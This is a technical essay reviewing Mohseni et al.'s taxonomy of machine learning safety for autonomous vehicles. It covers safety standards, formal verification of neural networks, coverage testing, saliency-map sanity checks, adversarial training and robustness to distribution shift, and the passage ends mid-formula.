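# Mohseni et al.'s Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety

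## The survey and its three safety strategies

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) surveys techniques for making machine learning dependable in machines that can injure people, chiefly autonomous vehicles. Sina Mohseni wrote it with colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2022. In machine learning, engineers let a program adjust a model until its answers fit a large set of examples, instead of writing out rules for the task. A pedestrian detector built this way contains millions of numbers and no code that describes a pedestrian. It gave the right answers on most of the photographs its makers had collected, but anyone who wants to put it in a car has to ask how it will behave on the road.

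Mohseni's team thought that machine learning researchers and safety engineers had developed their knowledge of this question separately. Machine learning researchers had published many methods for lowering error rates, handling unfamiliar environments and detecting suspicious inputs. Safety engineers had well-established principles and standards, but these did not fit learned models well. The survey connects the two fields by sorting the research under three engineering strategies: inherently safe design, enhanced performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. The team intended it as a checklist that designers can use to see whether a system relies on only one kind of protection.

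### Road-vehicle standards and five gaps

Two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, frame the problem. ISO 26262 concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. It derives from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. Engineers who follow it derive safety goals from the hazards of the whole vehicle, turn those goals into hardware and software requirements, and test the software level by level against them. ISO 21448 concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has malfunctioned but the system performs inadequately or somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way. The distinction matters for machine learning. If a detector misses a pedestrian in fog while the camera, processor and code all work as intended, an engineer following ISO 26262 has no broken component to look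 for. Under ISO 21448, the fog is a hazard that engineers have to find, and they repeat analysis, modification and testing until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that the most demanding classes of the industrial and aviation standards allow a probability of dangerous failure of about one in a billion per hour of operation, or one failure in some 114,000 years. They contrast this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent for ordinary AI. The units differ (failures per hour, errors per prediction), but as a rough conversion, a detector that handles 30 images a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes over a thousand mistakes an hour. Most of those may do no harm, since the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but the 1% error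 rate doesn't show how many are harmful.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) identified five gaps between such standards and machine learning, which the survey keeps. One is design specification. Safety engineers expect to review a written description of what each unit of software should do. A learned model has training data instead, and photographs cannot express a constraint such as "never ignore a wheelchair". The model may therefore learn something different from what its designers wanted without anyone noticing. As a practical remedy, Mohseni and Pitale's group suggested splitting a large learned component into smaller ones with narrower tasks.

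The next gap is implementation transparency. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace requirements into the design, which nobody can do with a neural network's millions of parameters. Interpretability methods help a little. Researchers used one to find that a network for steering a car had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, which is reassuring. But nobody had shown that such methods give a complete account of a network, and developers used them mainly to improve their networks and seldom to support a safety assessment.

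Testing and verification run into related trouble. For ordinary code, testers can show that they have exercised every statement and every branch. In a neural network almost all the behaviour sits in the numbers, so running every line establishes little. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, is NP-hard for deep networks, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical time as the networks grow. (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had already judged about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 inapplicable to machine learning.)

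The gap in performance and robustness falls under SOTIF, where engineers may treat the model as a black box and try to improve it. Some errors remain after training, and the error rate on the open road may exceed the rate on the test data, so engineers also need to monitor the model at run time. A conventional monitor uses rules to detect a hardware fault, a software crash or an exit from the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds the vehicle was designed for). A wrong prediction may not break any of these rules. Engineers could monitor the model's own probability score instead, but it is least reliable where they most need it, because networks can give wrong answers with high scores on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs.

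### Three kinds of error

The survey's central notion is dependability, a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low in use. Let h be a model, x an input such as a camera image, y the correct answer, and D the distribution, unknown in practice, from which the pairs (x, y) come. The model's expected error is

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] = E[1{h(x) ≠ y}], for (x, y) ~ D,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In words, R(h) is the share of wrong answers that the model would give over an endless supply of cases from D. Engineers estimate it by the share of wrong answers on test data that they kept out of training.

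Generalization error is R(h) itself, the model's error on inputs of the same sort as its training data. For example, a detector trained on daytime city streets misses an ordinary pedestrian on such a street. Distributional error is the increase in error when the data in use no longer follow the training distribution. The cause may be a distribution shift, as when the same detector has to work in snow. It may also be an out-of-distribution input, for which none of the model's possible answers is right, such as a road sign that belongs to none of a classifier's categories. Adversarial error occurs when someone deliberately makes a slight change to an input. For example, a few marks that a driver would ignore can cause the classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit.

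R(h) counts all mistakes equally, so a missed child and a misread billboard each add 1. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had already explained why a low average error does not amount to safety. He defined safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove) about outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Minimising average error addresses the risk but not the uncertainty. The training examples may come from the wrong distribution. Even if they come from the right one, they may leave out whole regions of possible inputs, where the model's behaviour reflects only the assumptions built into its design. Averages also become stable over millions of cases, whereas a medical model may serve a handful of patients, for whom the worst error matters more than the mean. By Varshney's definition, a model that is dependable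 in the survey's sense could therefore still be unsafe.

### From four strategies to three

Against the three kinds of error the survey sets nine groups of solutions, three under each strategy.

| Strategy | Aim | Groups of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A model without errors in its intended conditions, or one that engineers can check for them | Design specification; model transparency; verification and testing |
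| Enhanced performance and robustness | Fewer errors, both in familiar conditions and under distribution shift | Robust network architecture; robust training; data sampling and augmentation |
| Run-time error detection | A warning, while the system is running, that the model is probably wrong | Prediction uncertainty; out-of-distribution detection; detection of adversarial attacks and guards against them |

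The scheme is based on Varshney's paper, which took four strategies from a general analysis of engineering and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. Its counterparts in machine learning were interpretable models and models that exclude features with no causal link to the outcome. In mechanical engineering, safety reserves are the margin between the load a structure can bear and the load it is expected to carry. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as with a fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. In machine learning, the model declines to answer and a person takes over. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as warnings, training, audits and, for software, an interface that helps operators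 avoid mistakes.

In their workshop paper, a December 2019 preprint, Mohseni and colleagues cited all four strategies, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on safe fail and what they called safety margins. The first version of the survey appeared in June 2021 as *Practical Machine Learning Safety* and covered more than 250 papers. A March 2022 revision raised the number to 300 and introduced the present title. Both versions have three strategies, two of them under new names. Human-AI interaction, the closest match to procedural safeguards, is outside the main table.

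Renaming the categories changed what they include, most of all for safety reserves. Varshney used θ for whatever the engineers do not know, such as the weather in which the model will have to work. R(h, θ) is the model's expected error under θ, and R∗(θ) is the error of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. In his account, a safety reserve limits the worst case, which is the largest value, over all θ, of either the ratio R(h, θ)/R∗(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − R∗(θ). "Performance and robustness" also includes gains in average accuracy, which can occur without any improvement in the worst case.

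Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best achievable error is 1% in clear weather and 4% in fog. Model A has error rates of 2% and 6%, and model B has 1% and 12%. If 95% of driving is in clear weather and 5% in fog, A's average error is 2.2% and B's is 1.55%, so replacing A with B improves average performance. But B's worst ratio to the best achievable error is 3, compared with 2 for A, and its worst difference is 8 percentage points, compared with 2 for A. By Varshney's measure, the replacement reduces the safety reserve. Mohseni and colleagues had already loosened the idea in their workshop paper, before the survey. They defined the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world, so a model that performs equally badly in both has a difference of zero.

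"Run-time error detection" is narrower than "safe fail". The older term, as the workshop paper used it, covered both a monitor that detects the fault and a plan for what happens next, such as handing control to the driver. The newer term covers only detection. A monitor in a car travelling at motorway speed may correctly report that the camera image makes no sense, but the report alone does not stop the car. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a later survey of such monitors, lists recovery mechanisms under a separate heading alongside error detection, which is closer to Varshney's meaning.

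Mohseni et al. keep the name "inherently safe design" but broaden the strategy to include after-the-fact explanations of complex models, which they place under transparency. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up to Varshney's paper, excludes these explanations from the strategy because they are not the rules the models actually use to make predictions. The exclusion is reasonable, because an explanation may help an engineer find a hazard, but the hazard stays in the vehicle until somebody changes the model.

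### The survey as evidence

Mohseni's team chose its papers in rounds. It first looked for shared attributes in key works on AI safety, software safety literature and the standards. It then searched conference proceedings, journals and Google Scholar, aiming for reasonable coverage and a balanced number of papers on each attribute. This is a sensible way to write a primer, but because the team tried to even out the numbers, the count of papers under a heading is a poor guide to how much research exists, let alone how well it works.

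*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), by contrast, is a systematic review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their search terms, ran them on two databases with a closing date of 1 November 2023, and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The databases yielded 2,666 papers and the citations another 117, and they used three stated rules to cut these to 383. Because they counted, they can report that noise and outliers were the risk that papers in their sample addressed most often, and that about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with analytical proofs, often without experiments. However, one of the rules excludes work on a very particular application that has no broader lesson, and an engineer of autonomous vehicles might well want to read some of that work.

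Neither sort of review can establish whether a technique makes vehicles safer. A literature review can show that a method exists, which failure it was designed to address, and what its inventors measured. Those measurements can't simply be added up, because they come from different datasets, models and definitions of error. A designer who has covered all nine categories therefore still has no failure rate to compare with one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Several techniques also don't necessarily provide several independent protections, since a detector and a monitor trained on the same photographs may both miss the same pedestrian.

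Adversarial examples don't fit neatly into the scheme. In the workshop paper, Mohseni and colleagues counted deliberate exploitation of a weakness as a security concern, not a safety concern, and their table has no row for it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* makes adversarial error one of its three error types, with training methods against it under one strategy and detectors under another. Including it seems right, because a person in front of a car is in the same danger whether an attacker or fog caused the mistake. But the older distinction was useful because attackers, unlike fog, adapt. As the workshop paper also acknowledged, they design stronger attacks against current defences. A success rate against last year's attacks therefore predicts less than a success rate in last year's fog, which is easy to forget when the survey places the two side by side.

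Other surveys organize much of the same material differently. Ashmore and colleagues follow the lifecycle of a model, from data management through training and verification to deployment, and set out what developers should be able to assure at each stage. Hendrycks and colleagues list research problems in robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend) and the safety of the wider setting in which the system operates. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues sort by whether AI is used in the product, in learning while the product runs, or in the process of developing it. An engineer planning a project will probably get more from the lifecycle, because it shows when each piece of evidence is needed. Mohseni et al.'s sorting by strategy suits design reviews, where engineers ask what else would keep an error from causing an accident if one protection fails. It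 has no heading for alignment, which matters less for a pedestrian detector than for a system that chooses its own actions.

Later work has taken up the categories. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* summarises the workshop scheme alongside the survey's, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) adopts the three strategies, then works mainly with inherently safe design and run-time error detection. That choice suits certification. A better average accuracy gives a certifier little basis for approval, whereas an outsider could at least check a proof about a stated set of inputs or a monitor with a known rate of missed errors.

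## Inherently safe design: what can be proved, tested or explained

Inherently safe design is the strictest of the three strategies because it requires a model that has no errors or one that engineers can verify has none. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* describes this as an open problem for learned models and as trivial for ordinary code. The paper overstates how easy it is to verify ordinary code. Programmers have machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, but most software has no such proof. Ordinary code is still easier to verify when programmers can define correct behavior precisely, as they can for a sorting routine.

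### Writing the property down

A formal proof shows that a system S has a property P when it operates in an environment E. For the sorting routine, S is the code, E is every list of numbers, and P is that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. For a pedestrian detector, S is the trained network, whose weights engineers know exactly. E would be every image the camera could record within the operational design domain, and P would be that the detector reports a pedestrian if and only if the image contains one. Stating P mathematically would require a formula that takes in pixels and gives the right answer. Engineers train networks because nobody can write that formula.

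They can write partial specifications. The most common is local robustness. Take a photograph x₀ that a person has labelled c, and require the model f to give the same answer for every image near it:

f(x) = c for every x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε.

This check doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled x₀. But it covers only images close to that one photograph. A detector could pass the check on ten thousand photographs and still miss someone in a pose that none of them shows. A model that outputs "pedestrian" for every image would pass on every photograph of a pedestrian.

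Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last. Collins Aerospace, which made the network, requires the estimate to fall in a stated range whenever the sensor readings fall in stated ranges. For perception, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* recommends a modular approach by Dreossi and colleagues. Engineers state a property for the whole vehicle, such as keeping clear of obstacles, and search for misclassifications that would make the vehicle violate it, so the detector doesn't need a complete specification of its own.

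### Exact solvers and bounds

Once P and E exist, the difficulty is computation. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged (on) or turn a negative one into zero (off). For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the solver only has to check a linear formula, which is easy. An exact solver can therefore work through the combinations, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ of them. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have only 300 neurons each, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

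Good solvers rule out most combinations early, but no known method does so quickly for every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) attributes the proof that verification is hard to the 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex. The proof relies on a classic logic puzzle, which is to decide whether any assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. For any such puzzle, one can build a ReLU network whose output crosses a threshold only for a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every such puzzle fast.

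A cheaper method calculates bounds. Interval arithmetic starts with the range of each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. A positive weight carries the low end of its input to the low end of the result, and a negative weight swaps the ends. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), output = h₁ − h₂.

At the input (1, 0), the neurons h₁ and h₂ give 1 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Suppose that a positive output means "pedestrian", and that the engineer wants to prove that the output stays positive when each input varies by up to 0.1. Under that variation, h₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and h₂ in [0.3, 0.7], so the output lies between 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

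| Each input varies by | Interval bounds on the output | True range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.1, 0.9] | [0.3, 0.7] | Proved positive |
| 0.2 | [−0.3, 1.3] | [0.1, 0.9] | True, but the bounds fail to prove it |
| 0.3 | [−0.7, 1.6] | [−0.1, 1.1] | False: the input (1, 0.3) gives −0.1 |

With a variation of 0.2, the bound of −0.3 combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.2, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. Methods such as CROWN avoid this by expressing values inside the network as formulas in the original inputs. Here both neurons stay on, so x₁ cancels out and the output is 0.5 − 2x₂, which gives the exact range. Where a neuron might be on or off, CROWN bounds its output between two straight lines, which makes the final bounds somewhat loose again.

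These methods are sound but incomplete. If the program has no bugs, they never prove a false property, but they can fail to prove a true one. To make them complete, a verifier splits the problem whenever the bounds are inconclusive, for example into cases with a neuron on and off, and calculates new bounds for each. Given enough time, this either proves or disproves the property, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially.

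### Training a network for its proof

Developers can also make the network easier to verify by using certified training. This adjusts the weights against a calculated bound on the worst case, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses attacks that the developer has found. In the example, changing the output to h₁ − 0.5h₂ raises the lower bound for a variation of 0.2 from −0.3 to 0.15, so the proof succeeds. But this also halves h₂'s influence on the output for every other input, which reduces accuracy if h₂ was contributing to correct predictions.

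Even state-of-the-art certified networks make many mistakes on real images. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer stable for 66.04% when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.19% and 35.49%. A wider version of the 2-step network was slightly more accurate, but its certified share fell to 60.28%, while the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 6.58% to 14.33%. The wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

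Another approach limits every layer so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled such networks to a billion parameters and improved on earlier certified results for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by 8% at a radius of 1. The radius measures the change to the whole image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of 1 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each pixel by less than one brightness step out of 255, so the proof covers differences that no driver would see, even for a network this large.

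### What verifiers could prove by 2026

For scale, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* cited a method that handled networks of up to 10,000 nodes and checked changes such as brightness and contrast on small images. That figure is now history. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with splitting. Its results on ACAS Xu and four perception benchmarks were:

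| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 small networks | Ten rules for turn advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator, up to 68 million parameters | Estimated distance to a vehicle matches the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
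| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | Same label after changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification has grown in scale. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some runs took days, and three tools now settle all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. But a large network may be verified only for a weak property. The 18 proofs for VGG-16 concern inputs close to selected images. The YOLO property allows the detector to add boxes around objects that aren't there, and the network takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers were right on over 95% of German test signs, yet no tool proved a single property for any of the three.

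The benchmark with the image generator comes closest to a meaningful E. A generative network produces road images from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings, so the verifier covers five dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. The proof then holds for every image the generator can produce, but these may not include every image that could occur on a real road.

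A faulty verification program can also produce a wrong proof. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. These counts include only errors that a counterexample exposed. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal a faulty verifier. The organizers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

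Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bounds to something closer to driving. They trained small networks, the largest with about 102,000 neurons, to steer a car in the simulator CARLA. At each of many positions along a road, they captured one image in clear weather and one in fog, and defined every blend between them:

x(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

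The verifier then had to cover one unknown number at each position. The researchers compared the average steering error over the route with the error that would take the car out of its lane if it lasted 1.85 seconds. The verdicts for fog, night and low sun agreed with test drives in all six cases on a simulated highway and in four of six on an arterial road. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not issue a certificate, because fog or darkness whose strength varied between positions could push the steering too far.

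On the arterial road, a network trained only in clear weather had an error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog, but 1.01 times at a fog strength of 0.41. It would have passed a check in full fog alone. Ghalan and colleagues use the peak at 0.41 to explain why the car left its lane on every foggy lap. But those laps were in full fog, where the calculated error was acceptable, so the measure seems not to capture what went wrong. Their method is a promising way to write down E, but its link to actual driving still needs work.

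### Coverage and simulation

Testing needs no proof, but testers have to decide when they have done enough. In DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool, Pei and colleagues replaced the statement and branch counts of ordinary code with neuron coverage:

coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons.

The two-neuron network shows that tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a failure. The single test (1, 0) activates both neurons, so coverage is 100%, yet the output turns negative at (1, 0.3). In the DeepXplore experiments, retraining on inputs chosen both to raise coverage and to make several networks disagree did improve accuracy. Because the inputs were chosen for both purposes at once, the improvement doesn't show how much coverage contributed.

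Researchers have since proposed many finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists versions that divide each neuron's range into sections or follow paths through the network. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that most studies judged such measures by whether they exposed faults or helped to generate tests. It also rejected one prominent candidate as a coverage measure because its values have no upper limit, so testers cannot say what share they have covered. For language models, *RACC* (2026) argues that counting all neurons equally obscures the signals relevant to safety with noise. This work gives testers no basis for converting a coverage percentage into a probability of harm, and high coverage is weak evidence in a safety argument.

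Scenario simulation is more directly connected to harm because it includes the vehicle. The toolkit VerifAI, for example, represents the environment as a set of adjustable features, searches for scenarios that violate a stated property, and analyses the failures, which developers can add to the training data. However, a search that finds no violations does not prove that there are none, and a simulated failure may not occur on the road.

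Realistic pictures don't settle that doubt. Before Ghalan and colleagues chose blended images, they tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images quite well (R² = 0.848, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the steering network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Simulated fog may likewise look like real fog but affect the network differently. A sensible use of simulation is therefore to choose which scenarios to try on a real vehicle, an approach *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* also mentions.

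### Explanations and their sanity checks

Engineers who can neither prove a network correct nor test it exhaustively may hope to inspect its reasoning. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an answer. Some methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, and others cover patches of the image and measure how the score changes. The two kinds of method can disagree. Near (1, 0), the output of the example network is 0.5 − 2x₂, so a tiny change in x₁ has no effect and a gradient map would leave x₁ blank. But covering x₁ by setting it to zero lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.

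A map can also look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either progressively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in these tests. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which often look sharper, stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random, and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. An engineer who saw the outline of a pedestrian in such a map could conclude very little about the pedestrian detector. Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, since a map may depend on the weights and still leave out much of what matters.

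Other methods look for concepts inside the network. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's internal activity to find directions that correspond to concepts a person has chosen, such as a texture. In language models, *RACC* uses internal representations linked to safety concepts to measure how thoroughly a set of tests covers them. These methods come closer to the traceability that safety engineers want. If engineers found a direction for "wheelchair" in a detector, they could trace the requirement "never ignore a wheelchair" by showing two things. The first is that the detector reports an obstacle whenever that direction is active, a numerical claim that a verifier could in principle check. The second is that every image of a wheelchair activates the direction, but proving this would again require a formula for which images show a wheelchair, and nobody can write one.

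## Benchmark experiments on robust training and run-time error detection

Researchers test robust training and run-time error detection by training a model, changing its inputs and counting its errors. To test a run-time monitor, they also count how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it rejects. Counting how many wheelchairs a detector misses in a set of photographs, for example, is much easier than proving that it never misses one.

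Most of these experiments use ImageNet, usually with 1,000 categories, or the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and simulated weather to ImageNet's test photographs. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs using ImageNet's original procedure and left them unaltered. People classify the old and new photographs about equally well, but models do worse on the new ones.

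### Augmentation and adversarial training

In data augmentation, developers alter the training pictures but usually keep the labels, so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. They may rotate a picture, shift its colours or erase a patch. AugMix blends several altered versions of one picture. CutMix pastes a patch from one picture into another and splits the label between the two pictures' classes in proportion to their areas. These methods take little compute, but developers have to guess which alterations will matter.

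Adversarial training replaces the guess with a search. Let f(x; θ) be the network's answer to the image x when its weights are θ, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The training objective, as *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* gives it, is

min over θ of E[(1 − λ) L(f(x; θ), y) + λ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

In words, the goal is to find the weights that do best on a mixture of ordinary images and the worst versions of those images. The worst version of an image is the one produced by the most damaging change δ that alters no pixel value by more than ε, and λ sets the proportions of the mixture. In practice, the program alternates between adjusting the image in small steps that raise the loss and adjusting the weights to lower it.

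In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain verification, the output near (1, 0) is 0.5 − 2x₂, and a positive output means "pedestrian". With ε = 0.3, the search raises x₂ from 0 to 0.3, which lowers the output to −0.1, so the network misses the pedestrian. The next training step changes the weights to raise the output at that point. Training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as much computation. The search may also miss the worst change, so its result is not a proof, unlike the bounds in certified training.

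*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024. The results under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained model of exactly the same architecture, where Bunzel could find one.

| Test and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy lost on unaltered images |
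|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 over the whole image | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points (30 models) |

Bunzel's headline figures are larger, with mean losses of 7.7 to 29.5 points, but they compare each robust model with the best ordinary classifier of any design. They therefore combine the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy lost by using an older or smaller network. The same-architecture figures are fairer, and those losses are still large. A car using a robust model would have this lower accuracy all the time, even if nobody attacked it.

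The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. The second figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under such attacks, since a better attack could only lower it. The share of images that a verifier certifies as robust for the same model would be a lower limit.

### Synthetic and natural changes

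Researchers can produce an attacker's pixel changes and artificial fog in any quantity. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) investigated whether robustness to such synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. Of these models, 86 had training or design features for robustness, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet's standard training set. The natural tests used only unmodified images, including ImageNet-V2, objects photographed in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames.

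A simple ranking by accuracy on the new images would mislead, because a model that is better on ordinary images is usually better on the new ones too. Suppose that one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images but loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. They defined effective robustness as

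ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. A model has positive effective robustness only if it beats the prediction.

Among the models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of just 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, so a model's resistance to attacks was no use in predicting how it would do on new photographs. More training data helped most consistently, but only slightly. The best result on ImageNet-V2 was a reduction in accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points, by a model trained on 300 million extra images. Another network trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

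Adversarial training did help in one natural test, which scores a model on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. In one of two such video collections, the adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network, started from a lower accuracy, so although they lost less, they were still on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

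Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that augmentation and larger models could improve robustness to real changes, particularly in texture and fine image detail, though these methods did not help with changes such as geographic location. The two groups disagree mostly about which natural changes to count. When Taori and colleagues tested the augmentation methods on Hendrycks's collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, they too found a sizeable gain of 11.2 points in effective robustness. If the pattern holds for driving, augmentation may help when a lens is dirty but do little when a car moves to a new country.

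The largest of these experiments, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), also found no method that was best in every case. It trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. Pretraining (learning from a large general collection before the task itself) and augmentation often brought large gains, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

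*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* warns that training for one kind of shift can reduce robustness to others, citing an experiment by Li and colleagues in which leading methods had this effect. Training can also reduce robustness within a single kind of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes networks trained on upright and strongly rotated handwritten digits. They did significantly worse on mildly rotated digits, and could do worse there than networks trained without any rotated digits. The problem did not appear with noise instead of rotation. Engineers who train a detector on clear days and dense fog should therefore also test it in light mist.

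### Whether large pretrained models changed the picture

Since 2021, many developers have started from models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match images with their captions, and can then sort images into categories that a user names in words. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* describes vision-language models as promising.

Pre-training has helped with some distribution shifts. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) measured the effective robustness of a range of pretrained models, the largest of which had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some did much better on sketches of ImageNet objects than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. On ImageNet-V2, the best model beat the prediction by only 1.80 points. I suspect that two billion web images include plenty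 of sketches, but that more images don't correct whatever subtle difference separates ImageNet-V2's photographs from ImageNet's.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models under six kinds of change, including geometric masks, inserted objects, corruptions and artistic renditions. They call these attacks, but nobody tailored the changes to a particular model's weights, so the results bear more on distribution shift than on a determined attacker. They counted how often a change spoiled an answer that had been right, and fitted

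failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images).

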